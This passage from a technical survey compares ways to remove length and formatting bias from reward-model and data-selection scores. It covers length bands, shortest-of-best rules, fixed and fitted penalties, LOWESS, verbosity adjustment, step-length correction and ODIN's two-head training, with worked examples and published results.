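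Zhang, Liu and colleagues also include a length penalty when they train these reward models. Each model learns a single aspect of quality, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and the method keeps the preference pairs whose labels get the strongest support from the models for the other aspects. This final selection has no length rule. With both the balancing and the penalty removed, the method selected far more pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. This is good evidence that a scorer's length bias carries over into the data it selects, and that correcting the scorer can reduce that bias.

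The effect on the trained model is less clear. One set of comparisons used scoring like Shen's, where 1 is a draw with the baseline. When the method kept 30% of the data, a Llama model scored 1.24 with the two corrections and 1.19 without them. When it kept 50%, the model scored 1.22 with them and 1.27 without. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think the judge in these comparisons favours long answers, and they report that their method stayed ahead on a length-controlled measure. When they varied only the penalty, a Qwen model's win rate rose from 11.7% with no penalty to 13.8% with a moderate one, then fell to 11.9% with the largest. They never varied the balancing alone, so its contribution is unknown.

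### How many bands are enough?

Inside a band, longer revisions still have an advantage over shorter ones, and wide bands leave more of it. To see how much, suppose that length follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cut it into fifths. The mean lengths of the five bands are −1.40, −0.53, 0, 0.53 and 1.40. The variance of these means is

(2 × 1.40² + 2 × 0.53² + 0²) / 5 = 0.90

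The total variance is 1, so 90% of the variation in length lies between the bands, where it can no longer affect the ranking. The other 10% remains inside them. The same calculation for other numbers of equal-sized bands gives:

| Number of bands | Share of length variance removed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 96% |

The statistician William Cochran found the same figure for five bands in 1968, when he was working on comparisons between groups that differ in some background variable. If smokers and non-smokers differ in age, for example, comparing them within five age bands would remove about 90% of the bias due to age. Five has been the usual choice ever since, according to *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification* (2016). But with only five bands, some bias remains however much data there is. *Developing and Applying the Propensity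 Score to Make Causal Inferences* therefore mentions using more than five bands with large datasets, or running a regression inside each band to deal with the remaining bias.

*Estimating the average treatment effects of nutritional label use using subclassification* (2014) shows this remaining bias in practice. The study combined 33 background variables into one number and divided people into five groups by that number. Within the groups, people who used labels more still had higher numbers. With ten groups, the numbers looked much more even.

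In the earlier constructed example, where the scorer adds half a point per standard deviation of length, keeping the top 10% by raw score raises mean length by 0.99 standard deviations. Keeping the top 10% of each of five length bands raises it by about 0.11. Most of this remaining increase comes from the two outer bands, which are much wider than the others and contain about 85% of the length variance left within bands. In the longest band, the kept revisions are still about 0.28 standard deviations longer than the band's average. Real lengths have a long right tail, which makes this band even wider, so an extra band boundary is most useful among the longest answers.

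A pool of thousands of revisions can easily fill ten length bands. Bands are harder to fill when a filter has to pick the best revision for each prompt, because each prompt has few candidates. In this case, the association between length and score within each prompt matters. Dividing eight candidates into four bands leaves two in each. The better of two candidates scores on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.42 for the best of eight, so most of the benefit of generating eight candidates is lost. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score from those of its candidates, pooling the candidates across prompts and dividing them into bands by adjusted length. The filter can then keep the revisions with the highest adjusted scores in each band, with at most one per prompt.

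### Adding format features

Matching on length doesn't stop a scorer from favouring bold type or lists. Selection can be stratified on these features as well, but the number of strata multiplies quickly. Five length bands, three levels of list use, and a yes-or-no split for each of bold type, headings and emojis make 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 120 strata. A pool of 1,200 revisions would average ten per stratum, which is just enough for a filter that keeps one in ten. In practice the strata would fill unevenly, because answers with headings tend to have lists and bold type too. Many strata would be empty or hold only one revision, with no others to rank it against.

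Medical statisticians have the same problem when they stratify on several patient characteristics. In a simulation with five continuous characteristics, *Confounding adjustment performance of ordinal analysis methods in stroke studies* compared stratifying on all five (1,024 possible strata) with stratifying on one score that combines them. Stratifying on all five left a bias of 0.04 in the estimated treatment effect, and the estimates varied by 41.6%. With the combined score, the bias was 0.02 and the variation 8.1%. Regression did better than either, with a bias of 0.00 and a variation of 3.3%. A filter doesn't estimate a treatment effect, so these numbers don't apply to it, but the problem has the same cause in both settings, which is too few cases per stratum.

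Matching on more variables leaves fewer observations that can be matched. Coarsened matching therefore keeps the features separate but divides each one into a few broad categories. If few revisions contain emojis, two categories, "none" and "some", are enough. Combining three length bands with the presence or absence of lists and of other formatting makes 12 cells, which average 100 revisions each in a pool of 1,200. But broader cells contain more variation, and with three length bands, 21% of the variance in length remains within the bands, twice as much as with five. *Generalized coarsened confounding for causal effects* describes the same trade-off and treats the choice of bins as an open problem.

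The other option is to combine length and formatting into a single style score. The developer could fit a model that predicts from these features alone the chance that a revision would pass the original filter, then divide the revisions into bands by that predicted chance. The idea comes from Rosenbaum and Rubin. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* considers the probability that a person receives a treatment, given that person's measured characteristics, and shows that adjusting for this probability is enough to remove the bias due to all of those characteristics.

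For revisions, this result means that among those with the same predicted chance of passing the original filter, those that passed and those that failed have the same mix of lengths and formats. However, stratified selection replaces the original cut-off with a new one in each band. The guarantee extends to the new cut-offs if style only shifts scores by a fixed amount, but it may not if style also changes their spread. The prediction model can also be wrong, so it is worth checking afterwards whether the kept revisions in each band differ from the rest in length, lists or bold type, one feature at a time.

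A combined score also treats everything that style predicts as unwanted, including any credit that a numbered list deserves.

### Preferring the shortest of the best answers

Bands hold length roughly constant and pick the highest score. A developer can also do the reverse, holding the score roughly constant and picking the shortest answer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses such a rule in a pipeline where one model writes answers, grades them and then evaluates its own grading. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer up to eleven times on a five-point scale, and the average grade is the score. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the top tier consists of the answers that score at least

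S_max − w × (S_max − S_min)

where w, a number between 0 and 1, sets how wide the tier is. The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the preferred answer for DPO. The longest answer in a bottom tier of the same width becomes the rejected one. When w is 0, the rule simply picks the highest and lowest scores.

Suppose the twelve revisions in the first table all answered the same prompt. With w at 0.3, the top tier starts at 6.76 and contains F, I, J, K and L. The rule picks F, which has 200 words, over K, which has the highest score but 400 words. With w at 0.1, the tier contains only K.

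The clearest test of the rule uses a simpler version of the pipeline, in which the model doesn't learn to grade better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* varied only the length rule in the fourth and last round of training and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Length rule in round 4 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (model before round 4) | 34.9% | 34.6% | 1,967 |
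| None (w = 0) | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| w = 0.1 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| w = 0.3 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Filter at 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

Answers were 12% shorter with w at 0.3 than with no rule, so the rule clearly controls length. Its effect on quality is harder to judge. The length-controlled win rate rose by about one point, which could easily be chance on a benchmark of 805 prompts. The raw win rate fell by four points. We would expect a fall when answers get shorter, because the benchmark's judge tends to favour long ones, but the answers may also have lost some useful detail.

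The plain length filter led to answers about as long as those with w at 0.1, but its length-controlled win rate was 2.6 points lower. This may be because a fixed limit most affects prompts that need long answers, whereas the tier rule compares only answers to the same prompt.

In the full pipeline, average length was 2,212 characters without the rule and 2,003 with w set to 0.4. The paper gives win rates only for the 0.4 setting, so the rule's contribution to the final length-controlled win rate of 39.4% is unknown.

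The rule has two weaknesses that bands don't share. First, it always favours short answers, so if the scorer already penalises length, the rule adds to the bias. Second, it depends on the score differences being real. When all seven answers are about equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is mostly grading noise, and the rule may choose largely by length. If all the scores are identical, the shortest answer becomes the preferred one and the longest the rejected one, whatever they contain. The paper reports that its five-point scale often produced ties, which was one reason for averaging so many grades.

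A pipeline that fine-tunes on filtered revisions could use only the part of the rule that picks the shortest answer from the top tier. This would probably shorten the model's answers less than in the experiments, where the long rejected answers also had an effect.

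## How are length and format regressed out of scores?

Stratified selection in effect subtracts a constant from the scores in each length band. This constant changes abruptly at the boundaries between bands, so a 149-word revision and a 151-word one can get quite different corrections. Regression makes the correction change gradually with length. The developer estimates how the score changes with length, subtracts the part of each score that length predicts, and ranks all the revisions by the remainder, the residual score. The developer can then use a single cut-off for the whole pool.

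### A fixed penalty

The simplest correction involves no estimate. The developer picks a price α for each character and computes

adjusted score = score − α × length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this penalty with α = 0.001, a value from earlier work. If a word takes up about six characters including the space, the penalty lowers a revision's score by 0.6 points per hundred words. Of the twelve revisions that illustrated length bands, F, K and I would then score highest. They average 307 words, compared with 390 for the top three by raw score.

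A fixed length penalty works badly across reward models because they use different scales. If the same scorer gave scores ten times as large, the filter would still keep K, I and L despite the penalty. Huang and colleagues found this problem with models trained by DPO, which can double as reward models. Their scores are usually so large that the penalty had no effect on most of them. The penalty also adds to the bias of a scorer that already favours short answers, as does the rule that picks the shortest of the best answers.

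Zhang, Liu and colleagues apply a penalty of the same form during reward-model training. They add a term ρ × length to the loss and set ρ themselves.

### A fitted slope

A developer can estimate the price from the scores instead of guessing it. The least-squares slope of score on length is

b = covariance of score and length / variance of length

and the residual score is

residual score = score − b × (length − mean length)

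For the twelve revisions, b comes to 0.80 points per hundred words. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Revision | Words | Score | Score predicted from length | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 5.9 | 5.09 | 0.81 |
| F | 200 | 6.8 | 5.89 | 0.91 |
| I | 320 | 7.4 | 6.85 | 0.55 |
| K | 400 | 7.9 | 7.49 | 0.41 |
| L | 450 | 7.2 | 7.90 | −0.70 |

The filter now keeps B, F and I, which average 207 words. Selection by band kept K instead of I. K scores half a point more than I but is 80 words longer, and the fitted length adjustment subtracts 0.64 points for those extra words.

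In the constructed example with normal distributions, where the fitted slope was 0.8, the correction gives

residual score = q + 0.5L + noise − 0.8L = q − 0.3L + noise

Quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length, and the −0.3L term in the residual score cancels it, so the residual score is uncorrelated with length. Keeping the top 10% by residual score therefore leaves mean length unchanged. Subtracting 0.8L may be too much, since the scorer's bias was only 0.5L.

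With normal data like this, the fitted slope keeps the same revisions as very fine length bands. Take a band so narrow that every revision in it has practically the same length, l. The scores in the band follow a normal distribution with mean 0.8l and variance 2 − 0.8² = 1.36, whatever l is. The top tenth of a normal distribution starts 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so the band keeps revisions with

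score > 0.8l + 1.28 × √1.36 = 0.8l + 1.49

Moving 0.8l to the other side gives

score − 0.8l > 1.49

The left side is the residual score, and the right side no longer depends on length. Every band therefore has the same residual-score cut-off, 1.49, which is also the cut-off for the top tenth of the whole pool.

The argument requires the average score to follow a straight line in length and scores to vary equally widely at every length, and real scores may not meet these conditions. Suppose half the pool is short, with residual scores that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half is long, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both halves average zero, so the residual score has no correlation with length. But a single cut-off for the top tenth keeps nearly 20% of the long revisions and about 0.5% of the short ones. A developer who reports only that the correlation has gone to zero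 could miss this difference. Either setting quotas by length band or dividing each residual score by the typical spread at that length would prevent it.

### Fitting within prompts

A filter that picks the best revision for each prompt needs the within-prompt slope. With L̄ₓ and R̄ₓ again standing for the average length and score of the answers to prompt x, the formulas are

b = Σ (L − L̄ₓ)(R − R̄ₓ) / Σ (L − L̄ₓ)²

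residual score = R − b × (L − L̄ₓ)

In the earlier example with three answers to a simple question and three to a request for a guide, this slope is −1 point per hundred words. The correction gives each answer to the question a score of 2 and each guide a score of 6, because length accounts for all the score differences between answers to the same prompt.

The remaining difference between 2 and 6 has no effect when the filter picks one answer per prompt. If the filter applies one cut-off to the whole pool, the difference would favour answers to the guide prompt, and the developer can remove it by also subtracting R̄ₓ.

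Eight candidates per prompt are too few to fit a separate slope for each prompt. The standard error of such a slope is about 0.38 residual standard deviations per standard deviation of length, so chance alone could produce a substantial correction in either direction. Sharing one slope among a thousand prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.012. However, a shared slope is wrong for some prompts if the scorer rewards length in, for example, travel advice but not in arithmetic.

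### A smooth curve

A straight line can also fit badly when a scorer's response to length bends, as it did with Hu and colleagues' judge. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate a curve. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

score = true reward + bias(length)

For two answers of lengths l₁ and l₂, the difference between their scores, or margin, is then

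score margin = true margin + bias(l₁) − bias(l₂)

They also assume that the expected true margin is zero at any given pair of lengths. Under this assumption, any difference in average score across all comparisons between a 100-word answer and a 400-word one must be bias, which the developer can estimate by subtracting the 400-word average from the 100-word average.

This strong assumption is false in the constructed example, where better revisions are longer, and the method would subtract the same 0.8 there as the straight line does. Huang and colleagues consider the assumption valid for a general set of prompts but acknowledge that it can fail for a particular set, such as one where every prompt asks for a concise answer. They also need the weaker assumptions that the bias changes gradually with length and that the dataset has enough answers of similar length.

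Their simpler estimator averages the scores of all answers within a fixed distance of the length in question. A wide window blurs the curve and a narrow one contains few answers, so they prefer locally weighted regression in a robust version called LOWESS. It works as follows:

1. For answer i, find the fraction f of all answers that are nearest to it in length. Let dᵢ be the distance in length to the farthest of these.
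2. Give each neighbour j, at distance dᵢⱼ, the weight (1 − (dᵢⱼ/dᵢ)³)³.
3. Fit a straight line of score against length to the weighted neighbours. Its value at answer i's length is the fitted score.
4. Compute how far each actual score lies from its fitted score, and divide by six times the median of these distances to get u. Multiply the answer's weight by (1 − u²)², or by zero if u is above 1, and fit again.
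5. After three rounds of refitting, subtract the fitted score from the actual score.

A neighbour halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood has a weight of 0.67, and one 90% of the way there has 0.02, so the line mostly follows answers of nearly the same length. Step 4 keeps a few answers with extreme scores from distorting the curve. The procedure needs no human labels or retraining, and it corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

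### Huang and colleagues' results on reward models

Huang and colleagues first applied the correction to 33 reward models on RewardBench, where the score is the average accuracy over four categories of answer pairs. LOWESS alone raised the score by 2.93 points on average. Subtracting the fixed penalty before applying LOWESS gave the best result, a gain of 3.11 points. A few models got worse, by about one point at most.

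It is odd that the extra penalty made a difference, because subtracting a straight line from the scores shifts every local line in LOWESS by exactly the same amount and leaves the residual scores unchanged. The additional 0.18 points presumably come from an implementation detail.

They also measured the correlation between score and length on RewardBench, averaging its absolute size over the reward models.

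| Correction | Average size of the correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.293 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.209 |
| Average within a window | 0.039 |
| LOWESS | 0.023 |

The drop in correlation from 0.293 to 0.023 confirms that the subtraction works, but any flexible curve fitted to the same answers it corrects should produce a similar drop. The correlation is also pooled across prompts, and the within-prompt correlation rose slightly in Lamparth and colleagues' later re-test.

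The accuracy gains on RewardBench also need some caution, because the shorter answer is the correct choice in 60% of its pairs, and in 90% of those in the category of difficult chat prompts. Most of the reward models favoured long answers, so lowering the scores of long answers would raise accuracy even if the method discarded some real quality signal. Huang and colleagues tested this indirectly by multiplying the fitted curve by a constant γ before subtracting it. With γ at 1, the correlation with length is about zero, but the average gain was largest with γ at 1.4, when the corrected scores favour short answers. A developer who tuned γ on RewardBench would probably overcorrect on data where longer answers tend to be better.

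A useful correction should leave an unbiased scorer's rankings unchanged. One test of this is the share of RewardBench pairs whose ranking the correction reverses. With LOWESS, the share was small for reward models with little length preference and grew with the strength of the preference, whether for long or short answers. The fixed penalty was less predictable, and for some models with a strong preference for long answers it reversed no pairs.

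Another test shows whether padding can still raise a score. Five language models answered the AlpacaEval prompts normally, then with instructions to give as much detail as possible, and then with instructions to be concise. Huang and colleagues measured how much each model's win rate varied between the three versions, relative to the size of that win rate. Across eight reward models, this variation was 12% to 38% with the fixed penalty and 9% to 12% with LOWESS. Asking for detail can improve an answer, so the ideal variation isn't necessarily zero.

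The method also works with prompted judges that give a probability instead of a score. If a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better than B, the margin is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The developer fits a curve that predicts these margins from the difference in length. If the curve predicts 0.5 for this pair, subtracting it leaves a corrected margin of 0.35, which converts back to a probability of 59%. A pipeline like Refine-n-Judge could use this method if its judge outputs probabilities as well as verdicts.

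### Preference tuning with corrected scores

Of these experiments, the one closest to dataset filtering used about 60,000 prompts. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B each produced five answers per prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers from each set of five formed a pair for DPO. Huang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 to compare models trained on pairs chosen by the original scores with those trained on pairs chosen by LOWESS-corrected scores.

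| Model and scorer | Length-controlled win rate, original scores | Length-controlled win rate, LOWESS | Characters, original scores | Characters, LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

Before DPO, Llama's answers averaged 1,967 characters and Gemma's 1,521. So the correction kept Llama's answers from getting longer, while Gemma's still grew somewhat. The fixed penalty did nearly as well, reaching 48.4% for Llama with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX. DPO also lowered average scores on eight other benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and both corrections reduced that drop.

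Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, ran a similar comparison with FsfairX and a smaller GRM reward model. Both corrections again raised length-controlled win rates in all four combinations. The fixed penalty lowered raw win rates in all four, and LOWESS lowered them in three. With Llama and FsfairX, for example, LOWESS raised the length-controlled rate from 37.8% to 43.1% and lowered the raw rate from 49.7% to 47.1%. The judge's preference for long answers could explain the lower raw rates, but scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, also fell slightly in three of the four combinations with LOWESS. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the corrections penalised long answers more than necessary.

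Their test on RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, supports this suspicion for one of the scorers. The more elaborately styled answer is right in the benchmark's easy part and wrong in its hard part.

| Scorer | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, LOWESS | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
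| GRM, original | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, LOWESS | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

After LOWESS, GRM does about equally well on both parts, as we would hope. FsfairX switches from doing much better on the easy part to doing much better on the hard part, which suggests that it now prefers plain answers. Its overall accuracy doesn't change. The fixed penalty, which looked crude on other tests, gives FsfairX its best overall result here.

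### Correcting for several features

LOWESS can use any measurable feature in place of length. Huang and colleagues counted the headings, lists and bold passages in each answer and applied the same procedure to that count. This raised RewardBench scores by an average of 1.81 points with the window average and 1.86 with LOWESS, again over 33 reward models. The researchers didn't train a language model on the format-corrected scores, so it is unknown whether the correction would reduce formatting after fine-tuning.

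They then corrected for length and formatting together by looking for neighbours that were similar in both. The gain was 2.58 points, less than the 2.93 from correcting for length alone. They suggest this is because the two features overlap and their distance measure weights both equally. Another possible reason is that RewardBench favours short answers, so a correction for length has an advantage there unrelated to formatting.

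Finding close neighbours becomes harder with every feature, much like filling strata. A linear correction needs less data because it estimates only one number per feature:

residual score = score − b₁ × length − b₂ × lists − b₃ × bold type − …

Here each feature is a difference from its average. If Φ is the column of features and R the score, also measured from its average, the coefficients are

b = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR]

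where E is the average over all answers and ᵀ turns the column into a row. The inverse exists only if no feature is an exact combination of the others. Using both word count and character count comes close to breaking this rule and makes their separate coefficients unreliable.

Fitting the features together matters because longer answers tend to have more lists. Suppose, ignoring quality, that a scorer adds 0.2 points per standard deviation of length and 0.5 per standard deviation of list use, and that the two features have a correlation of 0.6. The slope on length alone is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, because it includes part of the effect of lists. Subtracting 0.5 per standard deviation of length leaves a scorer that penalises length by 0.3 and still adds 0.5 for lists. A longer-than-average answer in plain paragraphs would therefore score lower than it did before the correction, relative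 to an answer of average length. Fitting both features at once recovers the true slopes of 0.2 and 0.5.

To hold length constant, the developer has to subtract both the length term and the list term of the joint fit. Lamparth and colleagues prove that subtracting only the length term sets the coefficient on length to zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged, at least on the data used for the fit. In the example, the scorer would keep its 0.5 for lists, and because answers with lists are longer, the filter would still keep longer answers than average.

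### Subtracting a verbosity score

A developer can also measure wordiness with a model instead of counting words. ArmoRM, the reward model from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), predicts ratings for 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then sets each objective's weight based on the prompt. The weights can't be negative, and most of the objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, so no choice of weights would remove the preference for wordy answers.

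They therefore adjust every objective rᵢ before weighting it:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity score

Each λᵢ is chosen so that the adjusted objective has zero rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated answers. This is the same approach as the fitted slope, but with a predicted verbosity rating in place of length and rank correlation in place of ordinary correlation. Unlike a word count, a verbosity rating could in principle account for what the prompt asks for, but it also brings in the mistakes of the model that predicts it.

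The final score may still correlate with verbosity after the adjustment. If each objective had zero Pearson correlation with verbosity, a sum of them with fixed weights would too, but ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt and its adjustment uses rank correlation.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model that supplied its language-model backbone. Wang, Xiong and colleagues changed several things at once and didn't test the verbosity adjustment separately, so its share of the gain is unknown. ArmoRM strongly preferred bold type in Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' tests, so the adjustment evidently didn't remove format bias.

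### A direct test on fine-tuning data

All the training results so far come from preference pairs. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, corrected a score that selects data for plain fine-tuning. Their candidates are long solutions to maths problems that stronger models wrote, rather than revisions, and the score is the average log probability that the model about to be trained assigns to each token of a solution:

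average log probability = (1/number of tokens) × Σ log P(token)

Developers who select solutions by average log probability per token assume that a model learns best from solutions to which it already assigns high probability. They average because a plain sum of log probabilities falls with every extra token, but dividing by length doesn't always improve the selected data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) tested it on a different score, the difference in implicit reward between two answers, and found no improvement.

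Wang, Miao and colleagues found that dividing scores by the number of tokens introduced its own length bias. They had four models each write five solutions per problem for the 800 problems in LIMO-v2, a curated maths dataset. They used each of four probability-based scores to select five of the twenty solutions per problem. All four scores favoured solutions with more tokens per reasoning step.

The cause is the first token of each step. A solution can go in many directions at that point, so the model usually gives the first token a low probability. In one of their examples, an eight-token step begins with a token whose log probability is −6.69, and the step averages −2.15. A 67-token step begins with −5.48 but averages −0.41, since the many easier tokens after it dilute the effect. If Z is the share of a solution's tokens that begin a step, then

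average log probability = Z × (average over first tokens) + (1 − Z) × (average over other tokens)

Longer steps mean a smaller Z and a higher score, even if the model finds every kind of token exactly as natural as before.

One of their corrections, ASLEC-DROP, simply leaves the first tokens out of the average. The other, ASLEC-CASL, is a regression. It fits

average log probability = β₁ × (first-token average) + β₂ × (other-token average) + γZ + error

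and then subtracts γZ from the score. For all the LIMO-v2 solutions together, γ was −0.68. If one solution has ten-token steps and another has twenty-token steps, their values of Z are 0.10 and 0.05, and the correction moves the first up by 0.034 relative to the second.

Huang and colleagues' regression attributes to bias everything that length predicts. ASLEC-CASL instead estimates the effect of step length while holding fixed how natural the tokens themselves are under the model, so its estimate is closer to a direct effect. It can do this because the formula for the average shows exactly how step length enters the score, whereas nobody has such a formula for a reward model. The fit is still only approximate, because Z multiplies the averages in the true formula and the regression adds it to them. β₁ is small (0.066, against 0.944 for β₂) mostly because few tokens begin a step, though Wang,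 Miao and colleagues take it as further evidence that first tokens should count for less.

They fine-tuned four Qwen models on the selected solutions. The table shows average results on four maths benchmarks after training on LIMO-v2. Local log probability, the strongest earlier method, averages log probabilities within each step and then across steps.

| Model | Average log probability | Local log probability | ASLEC-DROP | ASLEC-CASL |
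|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.4 | 36.5 | 44.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.4 | 44.1 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 65.8 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.8 | 30.6 | 40.6 | 45.4 |

ASLEC-CASL beat local log probability by about 12 points on average here, and by about 6 points with a second dataset, AceReason. On the fifth benchmark, GPQA's science questions, it also scored higher for all four models, by 3 to 12 points. The solutions it selected had similar step lengths to the ones it rejected.

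These gains look smaller next to random selection, which Wang, Miao and colleagues tested on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Solutions selected from LIMO-v2 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log probability | 15.8 | 59.4 |
| Highest local log probability | 20.8 | 71.6 |
| Shortest | 20.8 | 71.2 |
| Random, evenly from the four source models | 24.2 | 73.2 |
| Longest | 26.7 | 77.8 |
| Lowest ASLEC-CASL score | 28.3 | 77.4 |
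| Highest ASLEC-CASL score | 30.8 | 80.0 |

On MATH500, ASLEC-CASL scored 20.6 points higher than selection by the uncorrected score, but random selection also scored 13.8 points higher. The uncorrected score may have done worse partly because it selected mainly from one source model, whose steps were long, while the other two methods mixed the sources more evenly.

The solutions with the lowest corrected scores also did better than random ones, which is hard to explain if the corrected score measures how useful a solution is. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so chance could account for some of this. But the highest-scoring solutions beat the lowest-scoring ones for all four models, by 2.0 to 6.4 points on MATH500, so the corrected score probably carries some useful signal.

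The uncorrected scores selected solutions with long steps but fewer tokens overall, about 9,800 compared with 15,400 for the rest. When Wang, Miao and colleagues added total length to the regression, its estimated effect was about a hundredth of that of step length. Across two models and four benchmarks, subtracting this effect as well left one result unchanged and lowered the other seven by 0.5 to 1.7 points. These small drops are consistent with the table, where the longest solutions made better training data than the shortest.

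## How do reward models separate length from quality internally?

Regression corrects a score after the reward model produces it. Developers can also correct the reward model itself, either by training it to keep length out of its quality score or by editing the parts of a trained model that respond to length. In principle, this correction can use everything the model represents about an answer, while regression uses only a word count. In practice, most of these methods still push a simple statistic to zero, and the results depend heavily on which statistic is chosen.

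### Two heads on shared features

The idea began with two separate models. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) trained a small reward model to learn the length bias and a larger one to learn the real preferences. It combined the two as a product of experts, which multiplies their odds. If the small model puts the odds that answer A beats answer B at 2 to 1 and the large model puts them at 3 to 1, the combined odds are 6 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying odds is the same as adding scores. Once the small model accounts for length, the combined predictions improve less if the large model learns it too.

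*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality inside one reward model. A reward model is usually a language model that turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called features. A final linear layer, called a head, takes a weighted sum of these features to get the score. ODIN has two heads that use the same features, a quality head with score R_Q and a length head with score R_L. Training minimises three losses together.

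The first is the ordinary ranking loss, except that it uses the sum of the two heads:

ranking loss = −log σ( [R_Q(y⁺) + R_L(y⁺)] − [R_Q(y⁻) + R_L(y⁻)] )

Only the sum has to rank the answers correctly, so either head can account for a preference. Nothing in this loss decides which head should deal with length. A second loss does that:

correlation loss = |corr(R_Q, length)| − corr(R_L, length)

Here length is the number of tokens and corr is the Pearson correlation within a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's correlation with length is 1 and the quality head's is 0. ODIN computes this loss once for the preferred answers and once for the rejected ones. With batches of 128 pairs, chance would typically produce correlations of up to about 0.09 in either direction, so the quality head's training signal is rather noisy.

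The third loss is the size of the product of the two weight vectors:

orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|

The orthogonality loss pushes the heads to use different directions in the features, but this doesn't guarantee uncorrelated scores. Suppose the quality head uses only feature 1 and the length head uses only feature 2. Their weights are then orthogonal, but if the two features have a correlation of 0.6 across answers, so do the two scores. The correlation loss is therefore mainly responsible for decorrelating the scores.

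Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would trivially make it uncorrelated with length and orthogonal to any other vector, but the length head would then do all the ranking. Chen and colleagues guard against this with weight normalisation, which represents a weight vector's size and direction separately. After training, they discard the length head and use only R_Q.

The quality head is trained toward the same target as regression on length, which is a score with zero correlation with length. In the constructed example, the closest it can get to the true quality q is q − 0.3L, which is also what regression produced, plus noise. Training two heads changes how the model reaches this target, but doesn't show whether zero correlation is the right target.

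### What the quality head still prefers

Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. ODIN needs no labels beyond these comparisons, because a program can count the tokens. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

The correlation with length all but disappeared. Kendall's rank correlation, which checks whether pairs of answers come in the same order by score as by length, fell from 0.422 to 0.008, and the Pearson correlation ended at −0.03. Accuracy changed as follows:

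| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The gap between the last two columns shrank from 47.5 points to 37, which is still very large for a scorer with no measurable correlation with length. Where people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head picked the longer one more than half the time. Overall, it picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the human labelers.

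Some of this gap may be legitimate. If longer answers in this dataset are usually better, an accurate scorer should often pick them. Labels that favour the shorter answer would then include a larger share of mistakes, and even a perfect scorer would disagree with those mistakes.

Another explanation is that the correlation loss pools answers to different prompts. The model can then cancel the correlation by shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't affect the ranking loss, while still favoring longer answers within each prompt. In the earlier example, the simple question has answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the guide has answers of 500, 600 and 700. If a scorer adds one point per hundred words within each prompt, but scores the guide's answers two thirds of a point lower on average than the question's, the pooled correlation is exactly zero even though the longest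 answer to each prompt still scores highest.

Chen and colleagues measured only pooled correlations, so it isn't known how far this happened in ODIN. A pooled correlation of zero can't rule it out, and the accuracy table suggests that some preference for the longer of two answers remained.

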